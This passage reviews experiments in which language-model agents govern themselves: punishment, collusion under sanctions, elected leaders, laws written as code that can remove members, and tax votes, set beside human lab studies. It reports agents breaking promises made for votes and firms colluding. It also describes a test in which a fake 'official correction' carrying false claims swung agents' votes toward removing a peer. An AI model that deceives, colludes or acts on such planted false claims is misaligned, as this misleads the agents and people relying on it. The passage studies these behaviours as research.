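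So the agents may have left out a punishment rule more because of what they assumed than out of sympathy for one another. Their proposal prompt described a society with a constitution, which suggests officials who carry out the rules, and it didn't mention that players could punish. People who know the alternatives make a similar choice, and most of Markussen and colleagues' groups chose a formal fine when it was cheap and effective. The agents must have thought, when they voted, that a penalty collected by the Overseer would cost them nothing.

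The Overseer also made peer punishment risky because it removed the poorest player. An agent that spent a token on punishment fell one token behind everyone who left the job to others, so a rule requiring punishment would have most endangered the agents that followed it most faithfully. But an agent near the bottom could benefit from punishing, because spending 1 token to take 3 from a rival could push the rival below it. This may be why agents with no rules punished so much, though the published figures don't show whom they targeted.

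The punishment rule is also a doubtful explanation for the evolved constitution's success. Agents under the evolved rules punished almost nobody, and full contribution alone accounts for their whole score. The threat of punishment is large enough to deter, since a player who keeps all 10 tokens gains 7.5 and loses 15 to the other five if all six follow the rule. Agents may have contributed because of that threat, or because the rule above the punishment rule told them to. Niranjani and colleagues could have separated the two explanations by rerunning the game without the punishment rule, but they report no such test.

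The part of the claim that holds up is that ten groups could have required their members to pay for punishment but adopted no such rule. This isn't good evidence of reluctance to punish, since deliberating groups did punish in practice and almost all of them voted for penalties. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* offers better evidence, because its agents readily drafted laws to remove members but nearly always voted those laws down, although removal is much harsher than a fine.

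### A rule in the prompt against a rule with consequences

Agents don't obey every rule in their prompts, although they obeyed "contribute 10 tokens" almost perfectly without enforcement. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of agents run competing firms that each decided how much of two products to make. Such firms can collude by dividing the market so that each dominates one product. The study ran 90 games without any rules, 90 with a written constitution forbidding collusion, and 90 in which a program monitored the market and imposed sanctions. The sanctions started with a warning, then rose to fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profits, and finally to suspension.

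Severe collusion occurred in 50% of games without rules and 5.6% of games with sanctions. The written constitution brought no reliable improvement. The size of the sanctions' effect calls for some caution, because the program fined firms for concentration and specialisation, the same two quantities the researchers used to calculate the collusion score. This doesn't affect the result for the written constitution.

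The difference may arise because "contribute 10 tokens" names an exact action, while a ban on collusion leaves the agent to judge whether its own output counts as collusion. The firms were also supposed to maximise profits, so the ban conflicted with their goal. The two studies also used different models, so comparing them can't show which of these matters.

An office can also exist only in words. *AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, August 2026) reports an experiment in which six agents need energy to keep going. Each starts with 38 units and uses 3 a day, plus 0.08 for every call to its model. At the average rate of use, an agent that gains no energy lasts about eight days. New energy comes only from three cybersecurity puzzles a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, and each puzzle goes to a single agent.

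The agents elect a leader. In "Allocator" worlds, the winner decides who gets the puzzles. In "Figurehead" worlds, agents campaign, vote and hold office in the same way, but the program hands out the puzzles at random. The main comparison had 12 worlds of up to 25 days, half on GPT models and half on DeepSeek.

Giving the leader real power made the agents more unequal. On an index from 0 to 1 that averages inequality in puzzles received and in energy held, Allocator worlds scored 0.085 higher. Leaders assigned themselves more of the work. But Allocator worlds had about 2.7 fewer days on which puzzles went unassigned, and the longest spell without work for any agent was 1.5 days shorter. The difference in inequality just met the threshold that Zhang and Shang had registered ($p = 0.025$). Its size is very uncertain because there were only three worlds for each combination of model and condition.

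The agents seem to have noticed whether the office was worth anything. In Allocator worlds, candidates promised access to puzzles ten times, and agents completed three trades of votes for access. Neither happened in Figurehead worlds. Nothing forced a winner to keep its word. Leaders kept four of the ten promises and clearly broke one. The other five count as neither, as a promise does when the candidate loses. One agent offered another a guaranteed puzzle for its support, won the election and gave all three puzzles to others. It later admitted that it had broken its promise.

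A text search of the agents' messages for such agreements found 169 apparent promises across the 24 worlds in the full study, but many were requests or hypotheticals. Zhang and Shang counted 54 after checking the messages against the records of elections and assignments.

They also changed the wording and the consequences separately, in four worlds each. Agents still competed for control of the puzzles after neutral labels replaced the political terms. Without the instruction to survive, they still helped each other, and all of them still ran out of energy. Changing the consequences had a much larger effect. When energy was still displayed but no longer limited what agents could do, transfers between them fell from 41 in the matched worlds to 1.

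Agents kept competing for office even when their survival no longer depended on puzzles. They held 89 contested elections and made 36 promises of access to puzzles. The average over the four worlds describes neither model well, because nearly all of those promises came from the two DeepSeek worlds and nearly all of the fall in transfers came from the two GPT worlds.

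## Laws written as code and executed

A fine or removal in a written constitution happens only if somebody carries it out. To avoid this problem, Gregory Rehm had agents write their laws as short Python programs in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* In GovSim-SelfGovern, his version of the GovSim fishery, an adopted law runs automatically every round, though groups can still pass bad laws or vote down good ones.

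### From harvest to law

Five agents running on the same model share a lake for up to 12 rounds. Each needs 7 units of fish per round. An agent that catches less draws on its savings, and it starves and leaves the game if those don't cover the gap. Each round then runs as follows:

1. Every agent decides how much to catch.
2. The agents discuss possible rules, and each may propose one law.
3. The program tries out each law on a copy of the game. If the law breaks the game's restrictions, its author sees the error and gets up to two chances to fix it.
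4. The model writes a one-sentence summary of each valid law. The ballot shows this summary and a list of what the law changed in the trial run, but not the code.
5. A law that wins a majority takes effect, and runs again every round until the group amends or repeals it.

A law can limit catches, set how much of an excess catch the violator loses, move resources between agents' savings and a common treasury, or remove an agent from the game. It can't create resources, remove the last agent, or set a catch limit so low that an agent would starve even after using its savings. The program checks these restrictions in the trial and again each time the law runs.

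Rehm used three lakes. The first always has room for 100 units of fish, which allows a sustainable catch of 50 per round when the five agents need only 35. The second shrinks to a capacity of 65 over the first few rounds, and its sustainable catch averages exactly 35. The third shrinks to 56, after which its sustainable catch is 28 per round, enough for four agents but not five. Over 12 rounds, its sustainable catches add up to about 380 units, while five agents need 420.

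Each lake had 40 runs with lawmaking and 40 without, with five per model in each condition. Groups without lawmaking could still talk. The eight models were two from each of four developers: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash and 122B, and Mistral's Small 4 and Large 3.

A run counts as a success if it lasts all 12 rounds and nobody starves. Agents removed by law don't count as starved, so a group can succeed by expelling four of its five members.

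### Do the laws reduce over-fishing?

On the first lake, 30 of 40 groups with lawmaking succeeded (75.0%), compared with 21 of 40 without it (52.5%). Rehm paired runs that shared a model and random seed. In 12 pairs only the group with lawmaking succeeded, and in 3 pairs only the group without it did. This gives $p = .035$, but correcting for the six such comparisons Rehm made raises it to .211, so the improvement is plausible but not well established.

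Lawmaking barely changed the overall rate of over-fishing. The total catch exceeded half the lake's capacity in 20.8% of rounds without lawmaking and 19.8% with it. Individual models changed much more, and in opposite directions. Without laws, Haiku groups over-fished in every round and emptied the lake in under three rounds on average. With laws, they over-fished in 47% of rounds, and four of five runs succeeded. Qwen 3.5 122B and Mistral Small 4 over-fished more often with laws than without. All five Qwen groups nevertheless succeeded and caught as much as the lake could sustain, but Mistral Small's successes fell from three to one.

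Some groups needed to catch more fish. Without laws, Mistral Large 3 never over-fished, yet agents starved in all five of its runs. None of its runs on this lake succeeded with laws either. So self-made law seems to have curbed over-fishing decisively in one of the eight models.

The advantage of lawmaking disappears under scarcity. Two of 40 groups succeeded on the second lake, with or without lawmaking. On the third, one group succeeded with lawmaking and none without it.

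Most of the laws that passed were catch limits. A limit restricts what agents can take and also gives them a number to aim at. A separate experiment in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) isolated the second effect. Four agents each requested part of a shared 100 units of computing capacity, knowing what all four needed. The program treated any request above 30 as a request for 30. The agents knew the limit in only one of the experiment's two versions.

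The limit did not change what agents needing less than 30 could get, but publishing it led some of them to request exactly 30. Such requests rose from 0 to 7 out of 256 among agents told to maximise their own payoff, and from 2 to 16 among those told to maximise the group's welfare. A short instruction to treat 30 as a ceiling and request only what the task needed reduced both counts to 0.

The effect is small, and the game lasted only one round, but the result still complicates GovSim's finding that a stated limit reduces over-use. Agents in GovSim tended to take more than the stated number, so stating it reduced what they took. When a limit is higher than some agents need, it can lead those agents to take more.

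Asking agents to care about the group can also lower efficiency. When there was no limit, GPT-4.1 Mini's efficiency fell from 0.997 to 0.825 when it was told to maximise total welfare instead of its own payoff. Some agents reasoned that this goal justified requesting enough for the wider group. Abdullah X noticed this only after the main analysis and treats it as a hypothesis to test.

### What agents propose and what they pass

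When they could make laws, the groups on the three lakes voted on 2,171 valid laws and passed 531. Rehm sorted each law into one category, counting any law that could remove members as a removal.

| Kind of law | Proposed | Share of proposals | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch limit | 1,012 | 46.6% | 358 | 35.4% |
| Welfare | 641 | 29.5% | 150 | 23.4% |
| Removal, with the agent named on the ballot | 366 | 16.9% | 6 | 1.6% |
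| Removal, with nobody named on the ballot | 98 | 4.5% | 7 | 7.1% |
| Other | 54 | 2.5% | 10 | 18.5% |

More than a fifth of the proposals, 464 in all, would have allowed members to be removed. Of these, 117 were made on the first lake, which could easily feed everyone. Qwen 3.5 122B wrote 148 of the 464, and the two GPT models wrote none.

Models that proposed many laws tended to get a smaller share of them passed, and these models also wrote most of the removal laws. This explains only a little of why so few removal laws passed. At each model's usual pass rate, about one in five removal laws (roughly 95) would have passed, but only 13 did.

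### Why removal laws fail

Proposing a removal is easy partly because the author doesn't have to choose a victim. Of 701 removal laws across the study, only 12 named an agent in the code. The others set a general rule, such as removing whoever joined last, and the trial run then revealed whom the rule would remove. On the third lake, when the ballot named only other agents, authors voted for their own law 66% of the time. When it named the author, they did so 19% of the time. (These figures leave out runs with extended reasoning, where the gap was just as wide.)

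The removal laws also tended to go too far. When full, the third lake can support four agents, so removing one of the five early would be enough. But of the 118 removal laws on that lake that named agents on the ballot, 91 would have removed at least two at once. By the time these laws were proposed, the stock may have fallen so low that a single removal wouldn't have saved the group. Still, a law that removes three of five agents needs a vote from at least one of those three to win a majority.

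Agents whom a law would have removed supported it 6% of the time. Even those it would have spared supported it only 18% of the time, so self-protection can't fully explain the low support. If all five agents had each had an independent 18% chance of voting yes, they would have reached a majority only about 4% of the time.

One of the 91 laws passed. In round 5 of a Sonnet 4.5 run, an agent proposed removing four of the five members, including itself. The vote was 3 to 2, with all three yes votes coming from agents who would have to leave. The remaining agent lasted until round 12, the third lake's only success under ordinary voting. A comment in the code described a fair lottery, but the code ranked agents by how long they had been in the game. All five had probably been there equally long, so their order in a list may have decided who stayed.

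### The same law with the removal postponed

Some removal laws apply only under a condition, such as stocks falling below a certain level. If that condition isn't yet true, the trial run removes no one, so the ballot names nobody. These laws passed more often than laws that named someone on the ballot, so Rehm tested the difference on single ballots outside the game.

One experiment tested agents' support for two versions of a law taken from one of the runs. When the stock falls to a set level, the law limits everyone's catch and removes any agent that can't meet its needs. In the immediate version, the stock was already below that level, and the ballot named the agent that would have to leave. In the deferred version, the law would take effect only if the stock fell to 10, and the ballot listed no effects. Agents voted for the immediate version 8.3% of the time and the deferred version 54.7%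 of the time, with over 470 votes on each. Haiku rejected the immediate version on all 60 ballots and accepted the deferred version on all 60. The deferred version got more support from seven of the eight models, and GPT-5.4 Nano rejected nearly everything.

Most agents noticed the removal. When explaining their votes on the deferred version, 67% mentioned it if they had seen the usual one-sentence summary, and 80% did if they had seen the full code instead. Seeing the code lowered support for both versions, to 35% for the deferred law and 4% for the immediate one.

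Rehm concludes that what agents legislate depends more on the form of the choice than on their ethical beliefs. But the two versions also have different consequences. A deferred removal may never happen. Groups passed 66 laws of this kind across the whole study, and only 24 were in runs that later removed someone. When a deferred removal does happen, the lake holds 10 units, enough to feed one agent for one round, so a voter could reasonably accept removal in that emergency but oppose immediate removal.

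A follow-up experiment varied the timing and the naming separately. The table shows the share of votes in favor.

| | Nobody named | Agent named |
|---|---|---|
| Removal happens at once | 15.0% | 9.3% |
| Removal waits for a crisis | 55.0% | 33.0% |

Timing made the larger difference. When removal was deferred, naming the agent mattered mainly if that agent was the voter. Support for the voter's own removal dropped from 54% to 15%, while support for another agent's removal dropped only from 56% to 51%. The ballot always listed catches and savings, so a careful voter could have worked out who was at risk without a name. The drop therefore shows that presentation matters, probably because many voters didn't realise they were voting on themselves when the ballot gave no name.

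### What a note in the prompt changes

In another experiment, Rehm asked agents to vote on a law that would permanently remove one named agent. Only the name in the law changed, while the prompt varied the condition of the lake and included one of 11 notes or none. Rehm ran each variation on eight models, with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 5,760 ballots.

Without a note, agents approved their own removal 4% of the time when the lake could feed everyone and 34% when it could feed only four. A note about duty to the community raised the 34% to 91%, and a note about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. The notes are short paragraphs, although Rehm describes each as a single sentence. The duty note also describes supporting hard rules that make an agent leave as a virtue, and includes a promise that sacrifice "will be rewarded at the end of the game". Rehm accepts that 91% is therefore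 an upper bound on how far framing can move the vote. Each percentage comes from 80 ballots, and the repeats add little information because some models gave the same answer every time.

The self-interest note tells an agent to put its own survival first and be skeptical of laws that would remove it, so the 2.5% shows mainly that models follow instructions. The duty note's effect is more informative because it was selective. Across the three lakes, it raised voters' support for their own removal by 36 percentage points and their support for removing someone else by only 6.

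Support for removing another agent fell from 50% to 22.5% when the prompt included a note on due process, which allowed removal only after a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning. A note saying that the removed agent would not survive lowered support only to 40%. Rehm concludes that due process deters agents more than a peer's possible death does. But the law met none of the three conditions, so voting for it meant breaking a rule in the prompt, while the note about survival described a harm without forbidding anything. A fairer comparison would use a law that met the conditions and see whether support recovered.

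Rehm finds it surprising that explaining why too many agents would exhaust the lake changed little. However, the ordinary prompt already contained much of this explanation. For the third lake, it included the supply, the demand and the fact that four agents could survive but five could not. Having this information may also be why voters here were more willing to remove someone than voters in the real runs, where laws often removed several agents and nobody guaranteed that the calculation was right.

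False information can be just as effective. In an exploratory test on Qwen 3.5 Flash, Rehm searched for a message that would win votes for removing an agent from a lake with plenty of fish. The most effective message was presented as an official correction and falsely stated that the lake could not feed everyone, that the agent had agreed to leave, and that it would receive support afterwards. Votes in favor rose from 3 of 40 to 37 of 40. Approval would have been easy to defend if the claims had been true, so the weakness is that the model accepted false claims.

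### Reasoning, a dictator and a treasury

Rehm also tested three changes to how groups governed themselves on the third lake, with 40 runs for each. One turned on extended reasoning, and another let a single agent enact laws without a vote. The last gave the group a treasury of 100 units, which agents could distribute only by passing a law.

| Version | Successful runs (of 40) | Average survivors at round 12 | Removal laws passed / proposed | Rounds with over-fishing |
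|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary voting | 1 | 0.45 | 5 / 147 | 58% |
| Extended reasoning | 11 | 0.82 | 47 / 156 | 35% |
| Dictator | 6 | 0.47 | 32 / 32 | 49% |
| Stocked treasury | 11 | 1.40 | 5 / 49 | 57% |

Groups succeeded at the same rate with reasoning as with the treasury, but 56 agents survived to the end with the treasury and only 33 with reasoning. All 11 successes with reasoning involved removing members, while ten of the 11 successful groups with the treasury kept all five agents alive. The groups that lasted 12 rounds with reasoning had about two members left on average, although the third lake can support four.

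Reasoning made agents pass more removal laws by making them more willing to approve laws of every kind. Groups passed 62% of all laws with reasoning and 24% without it. Rehm says that reasoning also made agents propose more removal laws, but the number of these proposals rose only from 147 to 156, and their share of all proposals stayed at about 23%. GPT-5.4 Nano proposed no removal laws without reasoning, but with it passed 29 of the 47 removal laws.

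Reasoning didn't help every model. Qwen 3.5 Flash's groups lasted 10.4 rounds on average without it and 2.8 with it. Yet with the treasury, all five of that model's groups succeeded.

Five agents needed about 40 units more than the lake could sustain, and the treasury held more than twice that amount. Even so, five of the eight models never succeeded with it. One Mistral Small group passed a law to top up poor agents' savings but forgot to deduct the money from the treasury. No agent was poor enough to trigger the payment during the trial run, so the program detected no error. Once a payment was due, the program would cancel the payment for creating resources from nothing. Trial runs can therefore miss mistakes in a law for the same reason they can leave a removal off the ballot.

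Only six runs with a dictator succeeded, even though a dictator doesn't need to win votes. The difference from ordinary voting is just short of significance ($p = .062$ before any correction). Four of the six successful runs used Qwen 3.5 122B and two used Sonnet 4.5. Rehm points out that dictators enacted fewer laws than voting groups, 3.27 per run compared with 3.73, so the result combines the effects of concentrated power and of enacting fewer laws. Timing may matter too. All seven runs in which someone was first removed in the opening three rounds succeeded, compared with one of the six in which this happened in round 6 or later. These are very few runs, and groups that acted early may have been doing better anyway.

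### How people vote to exclude

In laboratory experiments, people readily vote to exclude one another, and the threat makes them cooperate. In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2005), 128 Brown University undergraduates played in groups of 16 for 15 rounds. After every round but the last, they could vote to expel members. An expulsion required the votes of half the group, and everyone who voted for a successful one paid a small fee. Expelled players continued in a separate group with half as many tokens.

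Without expulsion, contributions fell from 67% of the endowment to 8%. When the same students then played with expulsion, contributions started at 83% and reached 98% in round 12. Groups that had expulsion from the start also contributed over 90% for most of the game. On average, groups expelled between one and five of their 16 members, depending on the treatment, and always chose the lowest contributors or those just above them. Votes also worked as warnings, since players who received some votes but not enough for expulsion tended to contribute more in the next round. Contributions collapsed in round 15, when expulsion was no longer possible, so it seems that fear of expulsion, more than trust, had kept them high.

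Removing one player from a group of 16 does the group little harm. In *Ostracism and the Provision of a Public Good*, Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero (2005) used groups of six, where each permanent exclusion removed a sixth of the group's original potential contributions. Participants still excluded 33 of the 96 people in the experiment over ten rounds. Those who remained contributed more than 80% of their tokens after the first few rounds, and the average was about 70% even when excluded players were counted as contributing nothing. Earnings also rose, although the evidence for that is weaker when excluded players are included.

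People will also vote to create this power. In *Voting on the threat of exclusion in a public goods experiment* (Dannenberg, Haita-Falah and Zitzelsberger, 2020), groups of five chose whether to play with an exclusion rule. Many chose it, even when it cost every player 20% of their endowment, and support grew over time. Groups that chose the rule contributed slightly more than groups that had it imposed on them, but the difference was not significant.

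Exclusion can also be temporary. Solda and Villeval (2019) found that players who returned after being excluded for longer cooperated more, but only when the group had not chosen the length of the exclusion. A quicker return led to less retaliation.

*Ostracism and Common Pool Resource Management in a Developing Country* is the closest match to the lake. In this experiment, young fishers in Ghana shared a simulated fishery and could vote to exclude a member at a cost to those who stayed. Having this option significantly reduced over-fishing, and participants were keen to exclude those who over-fished.

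People and language-model agents faced different choices in these experiments, so the results don't show that agents are more reluctant than people to exclude anyone. The people were mostly punishing someone for behaving badly. They voted on individuals, so nobody had to approve their own removal, and in the Brown, Bonn and Kassel experiments the excluded players still received tokens. Agents on the third lake had to decide who would leave because there wasn't enough food, and their laws often picked members by seniority or position in a list. Few agents had done anything that clearly deserved exclusion. An agent took more than the whole group's sustainable catch in at most about 1% of harvests. When *Restitution Over Deterrence* gave agents an obvious culprit, a greedy outsider, they did vote for sanctions.

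## Taxes and redistribution

When a lake can't feed everyone, the group can share what it has instead of expelling a member. On the third lake in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, groups with a stocked treasury kept about three times as many agents alive as groups without one. The experimenter had filled that treasury, but under a tax the members have to fill it themselves.

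A tax can pay for something everyone uses, move income from some members to others, or do both. A village that takes 20% of everyone's goods to build a wall does both, because richer members pay more for the same wall. Agranov and Palfrey (2015) point out in *Equilibrium tax rates and income redistribution* that paying the revenue back in equal shares is mathematically the same as spending it on a public good that everyone values equally. This kind of redistribution works like a public goods game with compulsory contributions and a multiplier of 1, so one member can gain only at another's expense.

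### Why a majority votes for a tax

Suppose three agents earn 10, 20 and 60 tokens, an average of 30. They pay a flat tax at rate $t$ and share the revenue equally. An agent that earned $y_i$ then has

$$(1 - t)\,y_i + t\,\bar{y} = y_i + t\,(\bar{y} - y_i)$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the average income. Every agent below the average gains and every agent above it loses. At a rate of 50%, the three end up with 20, 25 and 45 tokens, so the tax passes by two votes to one. The middle agent decides the outcome, and it votes yes because the one high income pulls the average above its own. If nothing else changed, the two poorer agents would both want a rate of 100%, which would leave everyone with 30.

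But people who keep less of what they earn may work less. Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard included this effect in a well-known 1981 model, which Agranov and Palfrey adapted for the laboratory. In their version, an agent with productivity $w$ that does $x$ units of work earns $wx$ and bears an effort cost of $x^2/2$. With three agents, each gets a third of its own tax back through the rebate, so its best response is to cut its work by two-thirds of the tax rate. A 45% tax therefore reduces every agent's work and pre-tax earnings by 30%.

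If the three agents would earn 10, 20 and 60 tokens without a tax, the model gives these results:

| | Low earner | Middle earner | High earner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings with no tax | 10 | 20 | 60 | 90 |
| Earnings before a 45% tax | 7 | 14 | 42 | 63 |
| Payoff after effort, no tax | 5.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 45.0 |
| Payoff after effort, 45% tax | 10.9 | 12.3 | 17.9 | 41.0 |
| Payoff after effort, 100% tax | 9.4 | 8.9 | 6.7 | 25.0 |

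The middle earner now prefers a moderate tax, since a rate of 100% would leave it worse off than no tax at all. For an agent below the average in a group of three, the best rate is

$$t^* = \frac{\bar{y} - y}{\tfrac{4}{3}\bar{y} - \tfrac{8}{9}y}$$

where $y$ and $\bar{y}$ are its own and the average income without a tax. This gives 45% for the middle earner and 64% for the low earner, while the high earner wants no tax. The middle earner's choice wins any vote between two rates, because the high earner joins it against a higher rate and the low earner joins it against a lower one.

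The theory also predicts that more inequality leads to higher taxes. If the high earner made 90 tokens instead of 60, the middle earner's ideal rate would rise to 56%, even though its own income hadn't changed. Language-model agents would behave this way only if they voted for their own payoff and foresaw how the tax would change everyone's work.

### A tax on Minecraft villagers

*Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024), from the company Altera, showed early on that language-model agents can pay a tax and change its rate by vote. It placed the agents in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make things from them. Each run of the tax experiment had 25 villagers who paid tax and voted, three influencers who campaigned for or against taxation, and an election manager.

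A run lasted 20 minutes. The constitution required villagers to give 20% of their inventory in tax. Every two minutes they received a signal and had 20 seconds to put items in a community chest. After five minutes, the villagers and influencers commented on the constitution. The election manager, also a language model, turned the comments into amendments, and the villagers voted on each one. The manager then rewrote the constitution, and everyone received the new text at the halfway point, before another five rounds of tax.

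Villagers paid about 20% before the change, whether the influencers opposed or supported taxes. In one run with anti-tax influencers, the legal rate then fell to between 5% and 10%, and payments fell to 9%. On average across four runs of each kind, payments fell after an anti-tax campaign and rose after a pro-tax one.

The researchers also ran versions in which the influencers campaigned but the constitution stayed the same whatever the villagers wanted, and payments did not change. This is the experiment's best evidence that the amended text, rather than the campaign alone, changed what villagers paid. The agents seem to have followed the number in their instructions, much as agents in GovSim followed a stated catch limit.

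The vote is much weaker evidence of self-government. The experimenters scripted the starting rate, the timetable, the tax signals, the election manager's role and the influencers' opinions. The preferred tax rate is around 5-10% in the sample prompt for an anti-tax influencer and at least 25% in the pro-tax prompt. The constitution later contained the same 5-10% range. Influencers' comments also went directly to the election manager, so their preferred rate could have reached the ballot even if they hadn't persuaded any villagers.

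The villagers decided what to say about the constitution, how to vote and how much to put in the chest, but their comments were answers to a question about what should change. The voting prompt included the instruction to "look at all amendment proposals presented to you and vote for them", which a model could easily read as an instruction to approve everything. Every run had influencers on one side or the other, so we don't know what rate the villagers would have chosen without them.

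Compliance was more voluntary here than under the automatic fines described earlier, because Ahn and colleagues left out guards and police. In several runs, though, a villager whose occupation was guard chose to stand by the chests. The villagers may also have had little reason to keep their goods, and an experiment in which agents profit by evading a tax is a harder test. The published account doesn't describe anyone spending or sharing out the contents of the chests, so the purpose of the tax is unclear.

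In another version, the agents lacked several components, including the one that tracks what other agents think and feel. These agents paid more after the halfway point even when the influencers opposed taxes. Ahn and colleagues take this as evidence that influence spreads only through agents with those components. The result also shows that payments can change in a direction nobody campaigned for, so the frozen constitution was a necessary check.

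### Workers and an elected planner

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates an economy in which the tax explicitly redistributes income. Each worker has a fixed skill level, drawn from a distribution fitted to US income data, and chooses to work between 0 and 100 hours a week. Its income is its skill multiplied by its hours. Another agent, the planner, sets a tax rate for each income bracket. The program collects the tax, so workers can respond by working less but can't evade it. The program then pays every worker an equal share of the revenue.

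The planner keeps its rates for a "tax year", normally 128 rounds, while the workers adjust their hours. It then receives data on how the workers fared and the best schedules it has tried so far, and can move each rate by up to 20 percentage points. With tax years of only 8 rounds, the planner reached 62% of the estimated best result, compared with 90% at 128 rounds. Its goal is to maximise total welfare, which the program calculates by dividing each worker's utility by that worker's income and adding up these figures, so gains to poor workers count for more.

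With no elections, in a society of 100 workers running on the small model Llama-3.1-8B, the planner's tax schedule produced 93% more welfare than US federal tax rates. By making small changes to that schedule, the researchers found one that produced 114% more than the US rates.

These gains partly reflect whether workers approve of the tax. In this version, every worker has a written persona with views on tax, such as a teacher who thinks the wealthy should pay more. Each worker judges whether the current tax suits its persona and loses utility if it doesn't. Karten and colleagues set the penalty so that being one bracket away from the persona's preference halves the worker's utility. The planner can therefore raise measured welfare by setting rates that suit workers' personas, even if nobody's income rises.

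In the election runs, workers choose the planner by majority vote at the end of each tax year. Karten and colleagues describe the candidates in two different ways. In their description of the method, the incumbent faces a challenger generated by a language model, but in their results, workers elect one another. In both versions, candidates publish a platform before the vote. One candidate reasoned that lower rates in the middle brackets would win over company founders, and that teachers wouldn't oppose a modest increase at the very top. It also proposed a larger research rebate and a change to a payroll tax credit, neither of which exists in the simulation. Models can evidently imitate the language of tax campaigns, but voters may have supported policies that no winner could enact.

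#### Two workers against one

In a society of three workers, two kept electing each other. Their utilities stayed around 8,000, while the third worker's was about 25% lower. Karten and colleagues present this as a textbook case of a majority exploiting a minority.

It may be, but they report only this one run, and no version in which the same three workers had an unelected planner. A stable pair isn't surprising in itself, because two votes are always enough to win. The 25% gap could also have arisen without exploitation, since skills are random and never change, and the third worker may have been less productive than the others.

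The penalty for dissatisfaction could also explain the gap. If a tax that doesn't suit a persona halves its utility, a worker dissatisfied half the time but otherwise equal to the others would end up with 25% less utility than them. Being outvoted would still have caused the gap, but through the penalty rather than through income lost to the majority.

Ordinary redistribution explains the result less well. In Meltzer and Richard's argument, the majority taxes someone richer, who normally remains richer after the tax. The high earner in the table above gets a lower payoff than the other two only if the tax exceeds 75%. So if the third worker was the richest, the majority must have taxed it very heavily or imposed a schedule it disliked. If it was the poorest, an equal rebate should have helped it, but the other two may have kept taxes lower than it wanted. Karten and colleagues could distinguish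 these cases by reporting each worker's skill and taxes, and by letting the third worker choose the schedule in an otherwise identical run.

#### A new planner almost every year

In a society of 100 workers with three tax brackets, a new planner took over almost every tax year. Welfare jumped when a new planner found a very good tax schedule and drifted under a poor one. Karten and colleagues conclude that this trial and error can do better than a fixed optimal tax when workers want different things.

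One run can't establish that. When the schedule keeps changing, welfare will sometimes rise above a fixed benchmark by chance, so the comparison should use the average over many years instead of the peaks. It should also include a version that replaces the planner at random. If that version did equally well, the benefit would come from trying more schedules, not from the voters' judgment. A run at the usual settings has about 23 tax years, but these are not independent tests, because the workers stay the same and each election follows from the last.

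The turnover is also hard to interpret. Workers might have been rejecting planners whose taxes hurt them, or the model might just favor a new platform over a familiar one. Karten and colleagues write that these dynamics appeared without hard-coded voting rules. This can only refer to how workers decided their votes, since the program imposed both the annual election and majority rule.

#### Setting rates without asking the taxpayers

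Other experiments leave out the vote. In *TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a government agent set tax rates for 50 households over 120 simulated months, and the households chose how much to work and spend. Wang and colleagues scored each tax system by multiplying equality by average wealth. By the last third of the run, the agent's taxes scored higher than US federal rates, a standard formula for optimal taxes and no tax at all. This is evidence that a model can adjust taxes towards a stated goal, but the experiment did not test whether the households would have voted for those taxes.

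Agents had more control over redistribution in Rehm's fishery, where they wrote the welfare laws themselves. However, groups could pass several kinds of law in the same run, so the results don't isolate the effect of the transfers.

Equality alone is a poor measure of success. When agents used extended reasoning on the third lake, Qwen 3.5 Flash groups had the most equal outcomes, with a Gini index (a measure of inequality) of 3.4%. But these groups ran out of fish early, so they had little time to become unequal, and nobody survived to the end. GPT-5.4 Nano groups had the least equal outcomes, with a Gini index of 34.9%, but the most survivors, at 1.6 per group.

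### How people choose tax rates

Agranov and Palfrey tested the theory of majority voting with human participants, who had different productivities, chose how much to work and set a tax whose revenue they shared equally. In one version, the experimenters took the median voter's preferred rate directly. In another, two candidates competed by proposing rates.

Agranov and Palfrey report that average tax rates were almost exactly what the theory predicts for a selfish median worker. Greater inequality led to considerably higher taxes, and higher taxes led people to work less. Direct votes and candidate elections produced very similar rates. Altruism and dislike of inequality had a negligible effect on work and voting.

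Agranov and Palfrey also describe an experiment by Grosser and Reuben (2013), in which taxes did not reduce total income and the median voter was poor. Under these conditions the theory predicts a tax rate of 100%, as in the first version of the three-agent example, and people chose rates close to that.

Voters may tax people with other incomes less if they expect to move to those incomes themselves. *The Effects of Income Mobility and Tax Persistence on Income Redistribution* (Agranov and Palfrey, 2016) presents a theoretical model in which taxes are lower when incomes are more mobile and when tax rates stay in force for longer. Workers in the LLM Economist keep the same skill throughout a run, so a majority there does not have this reason to tax the minority less.

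People don't always choose taxes selfishly. In *Preferences for Redistribution and Perception of Fairness* (Durante, Putterman and van der Weele, 2013), 336 Brown University students chose tax rates for groups of 21. Payoffs ranged from $0.11 to $100 and mirrored the US income distribution. The computer drew one student at random and applied that student's choice instead of holding a vote, so nobody had to guess what the others would do.

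The students chose rates in up to three positions. They chose first as outsiders, whose own pay didn't depend on the redistribution, and then as members of the group who didn't yet know their income. In 7 of the 16 sessions they chose again after learning their rank, and they then strongly tended to pick the rate that earned them the most. But most were willing to pay to reduce inequality among other people. Overall, they redistributed 45% of income.

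Durante and colleagues estimate that the students put 81% of the weight on their own income, 15% on avoiding risk, 3% on fairness to the lowest earner and 1% on the group's total. When incomes were arbitrary instead of earned, the weight on fairness rose to 10%. This may explain part of the difference from Agranov and Palfrey's results, where everyone had a direct stake in the tax. It also suggests a problem with the LLM Economist's personas. The program assigns skills at random, but one persona presents the agent's income as earned by describing an entrepreneur who works more than 60 hours a week and sees taxes as a punishment for success.

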